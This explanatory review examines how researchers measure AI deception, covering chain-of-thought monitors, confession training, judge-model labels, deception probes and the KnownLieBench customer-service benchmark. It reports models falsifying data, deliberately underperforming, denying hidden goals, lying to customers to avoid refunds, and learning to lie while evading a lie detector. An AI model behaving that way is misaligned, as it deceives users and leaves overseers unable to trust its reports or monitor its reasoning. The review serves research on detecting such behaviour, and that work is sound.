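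OpenAI used tests of this kind on GPT-5.2 and then read through the monitor's apparent mistakes. In one set, the monitor had often flagged reasoning that explicitly mentioned the hint and appeared to use it. These flags counted as false alarms because a model grading the final answers detected no effect from the hint. OpenAI suspects that many of the flags were right about the reasoning, and that the labels were wrong because they were based only on the final answer. In another set, on deliberate underperformance, the monitor's misses appeared to be real errors. The model wrote that it should not use the hint, yet it was more likely to choose a wrong answer. Anyone who labelled those transcripts from the reasoning alone would have called them honest.

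### Training models to confess

Researchers can also ask a model for its account afterwards, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and some use the question "did you lie?" as a lie detector. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, proposed training models to answer such questions honestly. After its main answer, the model is asked for a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and this does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

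The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way. When its main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method assumes that admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn the reward. Whether that is true depends on what the judge of the confession can see.

Suppose 100 answers break an instruction, and the judge can find the violation in 70 of them. A model that confesses to those 70 and denies the other 30 will receive full marks on all 100. If it also confesses to the other 30, the judge may penalise those confessions as false because it finds no violation. Training would then teach the model to confess only to what the judge can find, and its confessions would appear to be 100% honest when 30% of them are false. Giving the judge tool logs and test results reduces this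 problem. The chain of thought also helps, but only with faults that the model mentions there.

OpenAI had already used a simpler method with a more reliable label in GPT-5's main training. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The trainers had created the obstacles, so they knew about them without relying on the model's report. On tests of the same general kinds, OpenAI found that deception fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5 on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images. The flag rate in ordinary use fell by a smaller proportion, from 4.8% to 2.1%. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to situations like those in training, and GPT-5.2's later results with missing images suggest that the gain was fragile.

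Later tests of Astra show why a model's account needs a separate check. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, according to OpenAI. Apollo could identify the falsification from the altered data, but it would have recorded some of these runs as honest if it had relied on Astra's answers.

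### Why training graders shouldn't see the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the chain of thought, it may give a low score to an attempt in which the model wrote that it would deceive the user. The model can then score higher by deceiving less, or by still deceiving but not writing about it. The grader can't tell the two apart, so it rewards both.

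Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of 1,000 replies, and its intent to deceive appears in the chain of thought for 60 of those 100. A perfect reader of the chain of thought would report a deception rate of 6%, although the true rate is 10%. If training on the reasoning reduces the 60 to 10, the reported rate falls to 1% even though the model deceives users as often as before.

Developers can avoid this by showing the grader only the model's answers and actions. This works like blinding, but it keeps the grader's preferences from influencing the reasoning that a monitor will later use as evidence, rather than protecting a label. The reasoning may still be incomplete or inaccurate, but the model has one less incentive to make it look good.

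Blinding of this kind can fail by accident. While OpenAI was training recent models, some graders saw the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that monitorability may be fragile under changes in training methods and data, and even under continued scaling.

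### Astra's reduced monitorability

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Earlier models had very little such control. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its chain of thought in only 0.3% of cases when the chain was 10,000 characters long.

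OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. Graders could still have affected it indirectly, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the answers they see. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the decline. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and that this increase correlated with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the graders, withholding the chain of thought from them did not prevent the decline.

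Astra also uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes each word. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the model's increased control. Several outside experts were more worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

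The decline makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both models continue each one with simulated tools, and judged their behaviour from the chain of thought. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. Less serious flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra.

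If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, flags would drop by the same amount with no change in behaviour. Such a large difference seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that monitors can recognise many of these without seeing the model's reasoning. It is more plausible for misleading reports, which can look like honest mistakes when the reasoning doesn't reveal the intent. A test with a missing search tool gives better evidence of improvement, because the evaluators knew the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra.

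Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the simulation. It showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI identified the excluded tasks from the chain of thought too, so Astra could have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without writing it down.

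## Lie detectors scored against labels from another model

OpenAI's monitors depend on a model's written reasoning. Researchers who train lie detectors often have only the conversation, so they label it with a judge model's verdict. This makes it affordable to label hundreds of thousands of conversations. But many lie detectors are also language models, which raises the risk that they make the same errors as the judge.

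Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used labels from another model to study why detectors that recognise one type of lie often miss others. One possible reason was that earlier detectors had been trained on lies the tested model didn't write, such as false answers researchers had inserted into a conversation. Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained detectors on lies that models wrote themselves under pressure. The project was part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a fellowship at Anthropic.

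### Twelve settings and two rounds of labels

The researchers used 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. Some settings reuse prompts from MASK. In a chess setting, the system prompt warns the model that it will be deleted if its rating rises above 1,200, which gives it a reason to choose a bad move. In another setting, the prompt contains examples in which a star marks the correct answer, and the researchers then star a wrong answer. If the model picks the starred answer and defends it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star, its explanation counts as a lie. The sycophancy settings test whether a model drops a correct answer to agree with the user. The "self-sycophancy" settings test whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

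At first, the researchers based the labels on changes in a model's behaviour, such as whether it agreed with the user more after a hint about the user's opinion. This rule labelled some random changes as lies. Suppose a model answers every question once with the hint and once without it, and random variation alone moves 10% of its answers towards the user's opinion and 10% away from it. The hint has had no effect, but the rule labels the answers that moved towards the user's opinion as lies.

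Hopkins and colleagues then gave the examples to GPT-5, along with a written definition of lying and the task's metadata, such as the correct answer. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for self-sycophancy. The new labels often matched the researchers' own reading of random samples better than the old ones had, but the researchers write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. The share of labels that changed is large compared with some of the reported differences between models. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases, Qwen3-80B in 23.8% and GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%, so another way of labelling could easily change their order.

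GPT-5 can't tell from one conversation whether the hint changed the model's answer or the answer varied by chance, because the conversation doesn't show what the model would have answered on another attempt. Asking the question repeatedly can separate the two. In a similar experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each question ten times without a hint and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. If the answer then changes when they add a hint, chance is an unlikely explanation.

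The labels in the star setting have a different weakness. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its own choice. It would then invent a plausible explanation without knowing that it's false, which isn't a lie if lying requires believing that what you say is false. Even if GPT-5 and a human reader agreed that the explanation leaves out the star, their agreement wouldn't show what the model knew.

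### Sixty-five examples checked by hand

To choose a labelling judge, the researchers compared five models with one human annotator, Khullar, on seven categories. The table gives the number of examples on which four of the judges agreed with her, calculated from the published percentages. It leaves out GPT-OSS-120B because some of its percentages, such as 19.4% of ten examples, don't give a whole number.

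| Category | Examples | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanations | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Games | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Factual questions from MASK | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Sycophancy | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Tool use | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lies from existing datasets | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
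| Total | 65 | 53 | 51 | 44 | 48 |

GPT-5 agreed with Khullar on 53 of 65 examples, or 82%. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 89%, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is only two examples. The researchers also picked GPT-5 because it did best on these examples, so its agreement on new ones would probably be a little lower. For games, GPT-5 and Khullar agreed on six out of ten, about what we would expect if both had labelled at random.

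The ten matches out of ten on sycophancy are reassuring, because relabelling made the most difference in that category and in self-sycophancy. The human check doesn't include self-sycophancy. The only published check on that category compares each judge with the majority vote of all five. GPT-5 matched the majority on 95% of examples, but that majority included its own vote, which is a mild case of incorporation bias.

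Hopkins and colleagues don't mention whether Khullar could see the judges' verdicts while she worked. If she could, the true agreement may be even lower.

### Scores above the ceiling

The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about a transcript. They trained each detector on half of the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and tested it on both halves. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95 after. On new types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the result from prompting the same model without any training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that they only prompted, reached 0.98 to 0.99.

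These scores are surprisingly high if GPT-5's labels contain as many errors as the human check suggests. Setting the true AUROC to 1 in Santilli and colleagues' formula gives the ceiling for a perfect detector when label errors are independent of its scores. With $p$ and $q$ now the shares of "honest" and "lie" labels that are correct, it is

$$\text{highest measured AUROC}=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.82, the ceiling is 0.82. A score of 0.98 would require labels that are right 98% of the time. Khullar should then have disagreed with about one of the 65, but disagreed with 12.

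This could have an innocent explanation. Some of the disagreements may be Khullar's own mistakes. If half of them were, the labels would be right 91% of the time and the ceiling would be 0.91. Her sample also gave most categories equal weight, while the test of Qwen3-235B may have had a larger share of examples from the easy ones. In the debate setting, for example, the system prompt openly tells the model to lie, which Hopkins and colleagues say makes the lies trivial to detect for a monitor that can read everything.

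The other explanation is that Qwen3-235B makes many of the same mistakes as GPT-5. Based on the figures above, shared errors could account for at most 0.16 of its AUROC if Khullar was always right, and at most about 0.07 if she was right half the time. These limits are inferred from only 65 examples, and the published results can't show how much of the gap is due to any one cause.

Shared errors are easier to explain for the fine-tuned detectors because they learned from GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 tends to label every change of answer in a sycophancy test as a lie, a detector trained on that test will learn to do the same, and will score higher for it on test examples of the same type. Hopkins and colleagues similarly suggest that a sycophancy detector may only have learned to recognise agreement. The detector hasn't been trained on GPT-5's labels for new types of lie, so wrong labels there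 will lower its score. If those labels are right 82% of the time and their errors are independent of the detector's scores, a measured AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 corresponds to a true one of about 0.81 to 0.89. The fall from 0.95 may therefore exaggerate how badly the detectors generalise.

It probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on a setting where models deny that they can draw with text characters helped with the chess setting, where models also hide an ability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Most of the improvement also came within the first 400 training examples, as one would expect if the detectors were learning a simple surface pattern.

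### When the detector has the judge's instructions

Hopkins and colleagues tried four prompts for asking a model whether a reply was a lie. One of them is almost identical to the prompt they used to get labels from GPT-5. Both have the same instructions, ten definitions of lying, six types of lie, transcript layout and answer format. The difference is that the detector doesn't receive the task's metadata.

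This matters because the definitions are broad, covering omission, exaggeration, evasion and statements that are true but misleading. Suppose a user asks a drug company's AI model why the company recalled a painkiller, and the model replies only with accurate remarks about the company's quality checks. GPT-5 could label this a lie because it is evasive, and a detector given the same definitions is likely to flag it too. A detector asked only whether the AI is lying might reasonably not flag it, since nothing in the reply contradicts what the model believes, but it would be scored as missing a lie. The first detector would appear more accurate only because it was given the same definitions as GPT-5.

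How much of Qwen3-235B's score the shared definitions explain depends on how well the model did without them. Three of the four prompts include the definitions. The fourth shows the conversation without its system messages and asks an outside evaluator to rate how likely it is that the assistant lied. Hopkins and colleagues credit the near-perfect scores to "simple prompting". If the fourth prompt was among those that reached 0.98, the shared definitions can have added at most a point or so.

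Gemma 3 27B provides further evidence against a large effect. It received the same prompts as Qwen3-235B, but its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and the type of lie. The judge's instructions are therefore not enough to reproduce the judge's labels, although a weaker model may also be worse at following a long list of definitions.

The missing metadata should also have put Qwen3-235B at a disadvantage. If GPT-5 labeled a reply a lie because the metadata contained the right answer, a detector without that answer would sometimes get it wrong. A large model can often supply the answer itself, such as how people crack passwords, but it has no access to what the tested model said when not under pressure. Qwen3-235B's score of 0.98 without the metadata suggests that the metadata seldom decided the label, and that GPT-5 judged most conversations by how they read. Two language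 models are most likely to make the same mistakes when they both judge this way, whatever instructions they receive.

Researchers could separate these effects by relabelling one sample of test transcripts several times and scoring the detectors' existing verdicts against each set of labels. GPT-5 could label the sample once with the original definitions and once with a narrower one that counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own neutral answer. People could then label the same transcripts using the narrower definition, with access to the metadata but not to GPT-5's labels or the detectors' scores.

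If the detector with the shared prompt loses its advantage over the plain prompt when GPT-5 labels by different definitions, the advantage came from the instructions. If all the prompted detectors still score well against GPT-5's new labels but score worse against the human ones, they share GPT-5's way of interpreting the text. If they score about as well against every set, shared error wasn't a serious problem. A sample of 600 would measure an agreement rate of 82% to within about three percentage points, and should include cases of self-sycophancy. The detectors wouldn't have to run again, so most of the cost would be human labour.

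### Labels that need less judgement

Other researchers have tried to reduce the judge's role by designing situations that determine the label. For the instructed lies in Liars' Bench, a program can work out the label from the model's instructions and its true-or-false answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* used a version with around 450 statements per tested model and 6 to 12 conversations about each statement. The probe received the question and reply but not the system prompt, so it couldn't score well just by detecting the instruction to lie.

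Liars' Bench also includes a later version of the weapons questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered incorrectly while openly saying that its answers were wrong. As in MASK, the label depends on how a reply under pressure compares with the model's neutral answers. A reply also counts as deceptive if the model denies knowing an answer it has shown it knows. Neither rule requires a judge to decide whether the model seems sincere.

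Such a label applies to only one model, since another model may believe something else. When Hollinsworth and colleagues reused these conversations to train probes for many models, they kept only those with the same label for at least two of the three original models, and treated the facts in them as common knowledge. This makes the data reusable, but it removes the lies that can be identified only by knowing what a particular model believes. A probe would be most useful for those lies, because a well-informed reader can catch the others.

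In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained some of the best-known deception probes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that these probes had an AUROC of up to 0.99 and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one test, the model works as a trading bot, receives an illegal tip and may trade on it. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. The conversation contains both the tip and the trade, so the label depends only on whether the reply denies them, unless the model regards the whole scene as role-play, as Smith and colleagues worry it may.

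A record inside the conversation is much better evidence than a judge's impression, but a monitor that reads the conversation can use it too. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim used the same scenario in their 2025 comparison of probes with text-only monitors. A text monitor that sees the whole conversation can find the tip and compare it with the denial, just as a labeller would. The scenario can therefore show whether a probe does as well as a careful reader, but not whether it finds lies that a reader would miss.

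When a language model supplies the labels, the errors it shares with text monitors should favour them over probes, because text monitors work from the same kind of evidence as the labeller. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on AI agents that they had given a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, with Claude Haiku 5.5 labelling which steps served the hidden task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. A few wrong labels could produce a difference that small. But when they set every detector to flag 1% of harmless steps, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Errors that the monitor shared with Claude Haiku 5.5 can't explain this gap, because they would have narrowed it.

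### What happens when researchers drop the unclear cases

Labellers are often unsure how to label a transcript, and researchers commonly leave those transcripts out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the transcripts that are hardest for a detector.

Suppose 60% of the lies and 60% of the honest replies are clear, and the rest are borderline. A detector ranks a clear lie above a clear honest reply 98% of the time. When one of the two is borderline it succeeds 85% of the time, and when both are, only 60%. Write $c$ for the share of clear cases, and $A_{cc}$, $A_{cb}$ and $A_{bb}$ for the three success rates. The AUROC over all the transcripts is

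$$c^2A_{cc}+2c(1-c)A_{cb}+(1-c)^2A_{bb}$$

which comes to 0.86. If the researchers drop the borderline cases, the same detector scores 0.98. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and a company that runs the detector on real conversations can't drop the unclear ones.

Dropping cases can also change which detector looks best. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each catch 80 of 100 lies and have no misses in common. A language model labels the transcripts and is unsure about exactly the 20 lies that the monitor misses, because they read like honest replies. After the researchers drop those 20, the monitor catches all 80 of the remaining lies. The probe had caught all 20 of the dropped lies, so it now catches only 60 of 80, or 75%. The monitor now looks better than the probe, although they caught equally many lies before the filter and all the remaining labels are correct.

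Hollinsworth and colleagues filtered their data in this way at several points. Their training set began with 455,899 rows, and a filter based on judge models removed 54% of them. Some of the removed rows were clear failures, such as a reply in which a model told the truth after being instructed to lie. Their estimate that 0.74% of labels are wrong applies only to rows that passed the filter, and it doesn't show how well a probe would do on the rest.

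The filter was partly blind. For conversations in which an AI model misreports a tool's output, one judge saw the intended label, a second did not, and a third, also blind, broke ties. A pair of replies could therefore pass with only one blind judge's approval. Requiring both blind judges to agree would protect better against a judge that simply accepts the label it has seen, but it would remove more unclear cases.

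In one of their tests, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship, rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that each answer contained a falsehood. The researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. On every model except the smallest, all four of their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes clearly separate flat denials from accurate accounts, but the filter removes answers that mix true and false statements or are vague enough to leave the judge in doubt, which may well include evasive official answers.

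Another test used models trained to deny a hidden goal. A judge given the goal sorted the replies into lies and honest denials. A monitor then read each model's written reasoning, and the researchers kept only the lies it flagged and the honest denials it didn't. Like Cooney and colleagues' filter, this removed lies that left no trace in the reasoning. The probes weren't given that reasoning, so they couldn't reproduce the monitor's verdict from it, but the remaining lies may still be the ones that show up most strongly in a model's activations.

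For one of the eight models, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was wrong, because the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal in that context. Their argument has some support, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. But they investigated the label because the probe had disagreed with it. Researchers who re-examine labels only where a detector does badly will miss the labelling mistakes that count in its favour.

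Some unclear cases have no right answer, so scoring every one as a lie or as honest wouldn't be an improvement. Researchers could instead report how many cases they dropped from each group and give the score with and without them. They could also choose which cases to drop with a method that has little in common with any of the detectors, such as dropping those on which people who haven't seen the detectors' scores disagree.

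### Training on a detector's verdicts

A detector's mistakes matter more if its verdicts affect how developers train a model. According to *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025), checking one long transcript from a coding agent in detail could cost thousands of dollars. A developer may therefore want a detector to choose which replies an expensive reviewer examines. Cundy and Gleave simulated this with 65,000 conversations in which the system prompt contained the facts needed to recognise a lie. Their simulated reviewers usually rejected lies that the detector flagged, but tended to prefer undetected lies to the truth.

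In some runs, the trained model deceived users in more than 85% of its replies while evading the detector. One model, whose detector had caught 57% of the lies in the training data, lied in 93% of its replies, and the detector flagged almost none of those lies. Anyone who relied on that detector to measure honesty would have concluded that the model was almost always honest.

Cundy and Gleave found the lies because they measured honesty separately, by having GPT-4o judge each reply. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time. An error rate of about 9% leaves some doubt about exactly how often the model lied, but it could not make a mostly honest model appear to lie in 93% of its replies.

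## A judge model tested against blinded human labels

Agreement with human labels, such as GPT-4o's 91%, is strong evidence that a judge model is accurate only if the people labeled without seeing its verdicts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a check that was blinded in this way. Researchers from four American universities tested whether AI customer-service agents lie when honesty would cost their company money, and used GPT-5.1 to judge the conversations.

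### Establishing what the agent knows

The KnownLieBench benchmark has 112 cases about refunds, security deposits, vehicle recalls and similar disputes. Each case falls under a written law or a retailer's published policy. In 64 cases the company owes the customer something, and in the other 48 it can rightly refuse.

Before each conversation, the researchers give the tested model the policy, the customer's record and the customer's message. They tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake, then ask whether this customer is entitled to, for example, a refund to the original card. If the model answers incorrectly, they don't score the conversation that follows. The main results also leave out the 48 cases in which a refusal is correct.

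The model then talks to a customer played by GPT-4o mini. In the control condition, the prompt tells the agent to resolve the request accurately. In the incentive condition, a private note warns that cash refunds will count against the agent and tells it to avoid giving one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The researchers call lies in this condition "emergent" because the note never mentions lying, although "by any means" comes close to permitting it. In a third condition, the prompt tells the agent to deny the refund and give a false reason.

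Like MASK, this method treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. But the correct answer comes from a written rule, and the policy and record stay in the agent's prompt during the conversation. The private note gives the agent a motive to misstate the policy but no reason to think the policy has changed, so the agent's belief is less likely to change than in some MASK prompts.

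The check asks the question only once, so a weak model can pass by luck. In a training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B passed about 70% of the time on held-out cases. If it guessed whenever it didn't understand the policy, and half of its guesses were right, it would have passed by luck about 30% of the time, as often as it failed. Those lucky passes would make up about 43% of all its passes, and a false denial in one of those conversations could be an honest mistake. This matters less for the 16 models with published pass rates, which don't include Llama 3.1 8B and which recognised 89 to 100% of valid claims.

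### How often the agents lied

Across the 18 tested models, agents made false claims in about a quarter of scored conversations under the incentive and in 69% when instructed to lie. In the control condition, none of the 16 models with published results made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made no false claims under the incentive, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made them in more than half of its conversations. A model's willingness to lie when instructed poorly predicted its behavior under the incentive alone. For example, with a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 88% of conversations when instructed and 9% when it had only the incentive.

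The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often agents lied. But among the 11 models that lied most, emergent lies succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% of the time with trusting ones. The researchers had told trusting customers to check fewer claims, which mostly explains the difference.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that ended with the customer receiving what the company owed. Its rate of lying under the incentive fell from 51% to 40%. The training signal came from the recorded outcome, so the model couldn't earn a reward by learning which lies GPT-5.1 misses. When the researchers instead selected conversations that GPT-5.1 had labeled honest, the rate hardly changed.

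### How the judge qualified

GPT-5.1 reads the conversation, the policy facts and the correct outcome, but not the private note. It must quote any false claim it finds, and a program counts a lie only if the quote appears in the agent's own messages.

To check the judge, two people separately labelled 60 conversations without seeing any model's verdicts. They saw only the dialogue and the relevant policy facts, so the private note could not influence them. They then resolved their disagreements to give each conversation one label. The researchers used 30 of the conversations while developing the grading prompt. They drew the other 30 from combinations of condition and trust level that they hadn't used in development, and the annotators labelled them only after the prompt was final. This design is much stronger than the one-annotator check by Hopkins and colleagues.

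To pass, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on each half, with people rejecting no more than 15% of its lie labels on either half. Three of the five candidates failed.

| Judge | Kappa, development half | Kappa, held-out half | Pooled kappa | Lie labels rejected by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.815 | 9.3% | Passed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | 0.883 | 2.4% | Passed |
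| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 2.6% | Failed |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.601 | 0.974 | 0.772 | 0.0% | Failed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | 0.720 | 11.0% | Failed |

With only 30 conversations in each half, a few conversations can decide which judges pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed even though its pooled kappa was almost the same as GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 came last of the five on the held-out half, but its kappa of 0.831 corresponds to only about two disagreements. It agreed with the human labels on about 93% of all 60 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 97%, and the true kappa from about 0.65 to 0.98, so the sample is too small to establish that GPT-5.1 meets the 0.70 threshold. The researchers ran each judge three times, which shows how consistent it is but adds no new conversations. They don't report how often the two people disagreed.

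The 9.3% is the share of GPT-5.1's lie labels that people rejected. The study calls this a false-positive rate, which usually means the share of honest conversations flagged as lies. The published figures imply that people labelled 42 of the 60 conversations as lies and 18 as honest. GPT-5.1 caught all 42 lies but flagged four or five of the 18 honest conversations, or about 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged one of the 18 and missed two lies.

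The 15% limit is lenient because lies were common in the sample. A judge that caught every lie but flagged a third of the honest conversations could still have passed both criteria. If only a quarter of the conversations contained lies, 42% of GPT-5.1's lie labels would be wrong at the same error rates.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Researchers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate of lying from the rate it reports. The standard formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. It inverts the formula for the measured rate given earlier for MASK:

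$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.93 flags 12% of transcripts. The corrected rate of lying is (0.12 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.93 − 1), or about 6.4%. Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 64 contain lies, and the judge flags 54 or 55 of them. It also flags about 66 of the 936 honest transcripts, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

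When lies are rare, the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, as it does with OpenAI's monitor. If researchers had estimated the 0.93 from 100 honest transcripts, the true value could plausibly be from 0.86 to 0.97. The corrected rate is 11% at 0.97, zero at 0.88, and negative below that.

The correction can also mislead when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge flags 12% of one model's transcripts and 14% of another's. The judge often mistakes the second model's pushy style for lying, so its specificity is 0.93 for the first model and 0.89 for the second. The corrected rates are 6.4% and 4.1%, so the second model lies less despite having more flags. Using 0.93 for both would wrongly rank the first model as lying less.

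KnownLieBench shows how hard it can be to choose the right specificity. For the 15 models whose conversations the researchers kept, the average emergent rate was 21.9%. With the sensitivity of 1.00 and specificity of 0.76 implied by the human labels, the corrected rate is −3%, which is impossible. In the control condition, GPT-5.1 flagged at most 2.1% of any listed model's conversations. Even if all of those flags were mistaken, its specificity there would be about 0.98, which gives a corrected rate of 20%.

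The second estimate is more believable. GPT-5.1 flagged none of about 190 conversations in which GPT-5.5 had the incentive, so it can't have a general false-alarm rate of 24% under that condition. The 18 honest conversations may have been unusually difficult, or the judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others. It is probably more likely to misread an agent that keeps recommending store credit without lying than one that offers the refund immediately. Human labels for each model would show how much the judge's errors affect the ranking.

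### Judges from other companies

Judge models may also show self-preference, rating their own output or that of related models too highly. GPT-5.1 found no emergent lies by either OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 mini. This could reflect leniency toward related models, but GPT-5.1 also found almost none by Claude Opus 4.8 and none by GLM-5.2, which come from other companies.

The other four candidate judges later re-graded stored conversations from three open-weight models. All four found more lies under instruction than under the incentive alone, so that result doesn't depend on GPT-5.1. But their lie rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 20 points for one combination of model, condition and trust level. None of the re-graded conversations came from an OpenAI model, so this comparison can't detect leniency towards OpenAI.

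In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. Seven models answered a sample, and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral scored the replies against the references. Naser and colleagues argue that using judges from several companies solves the problem of circularity because the question writer, tested models and judges "share no training pipeline".

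However, OpenAI models filled all three roles, and OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first. The ranking was the same with all three judges, so bias in OpenAI's judge doesn't explain GPT-5's lead. But every judge compared replies with GPT-5 Mini's answers, so changing the judge would not remove any advantage GPT-5 gained from resembling those answers.

Naser and colleagues also estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers contain hallucinations. They counted the questions on which the strongest models scored poorly, reasoning that a strong model would contradict a false reference. This method misses any error in the references that the strong models repeat. If 50 of 1,000 references are wrong and the strong models repeat 30 of those errors, the researchers would count only 20 questions and estimate 2% instead of 5%. They plan to have experts check a sample.

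Models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After accounting for other factors such as accuracy, being from the same company raised this agreement by only two percentage points in the first dataset and seven in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a judge from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors, particularly if both models are among the best available.

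Some of this agreement has causes other than a shared weakness of language models. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. If a dataset's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error.

Shared errors also affect how a judge compares other models. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and marks a reply correct if it matches its own answer. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the 80 that the judge knows. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the other 20, the judge will score it at 72. A stronger model gets 95 right, including all 80 that the judge knows. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on three of the five it misses, the judge will score it at 83. The judge's scores then show a gap of 11 points instead of 35.

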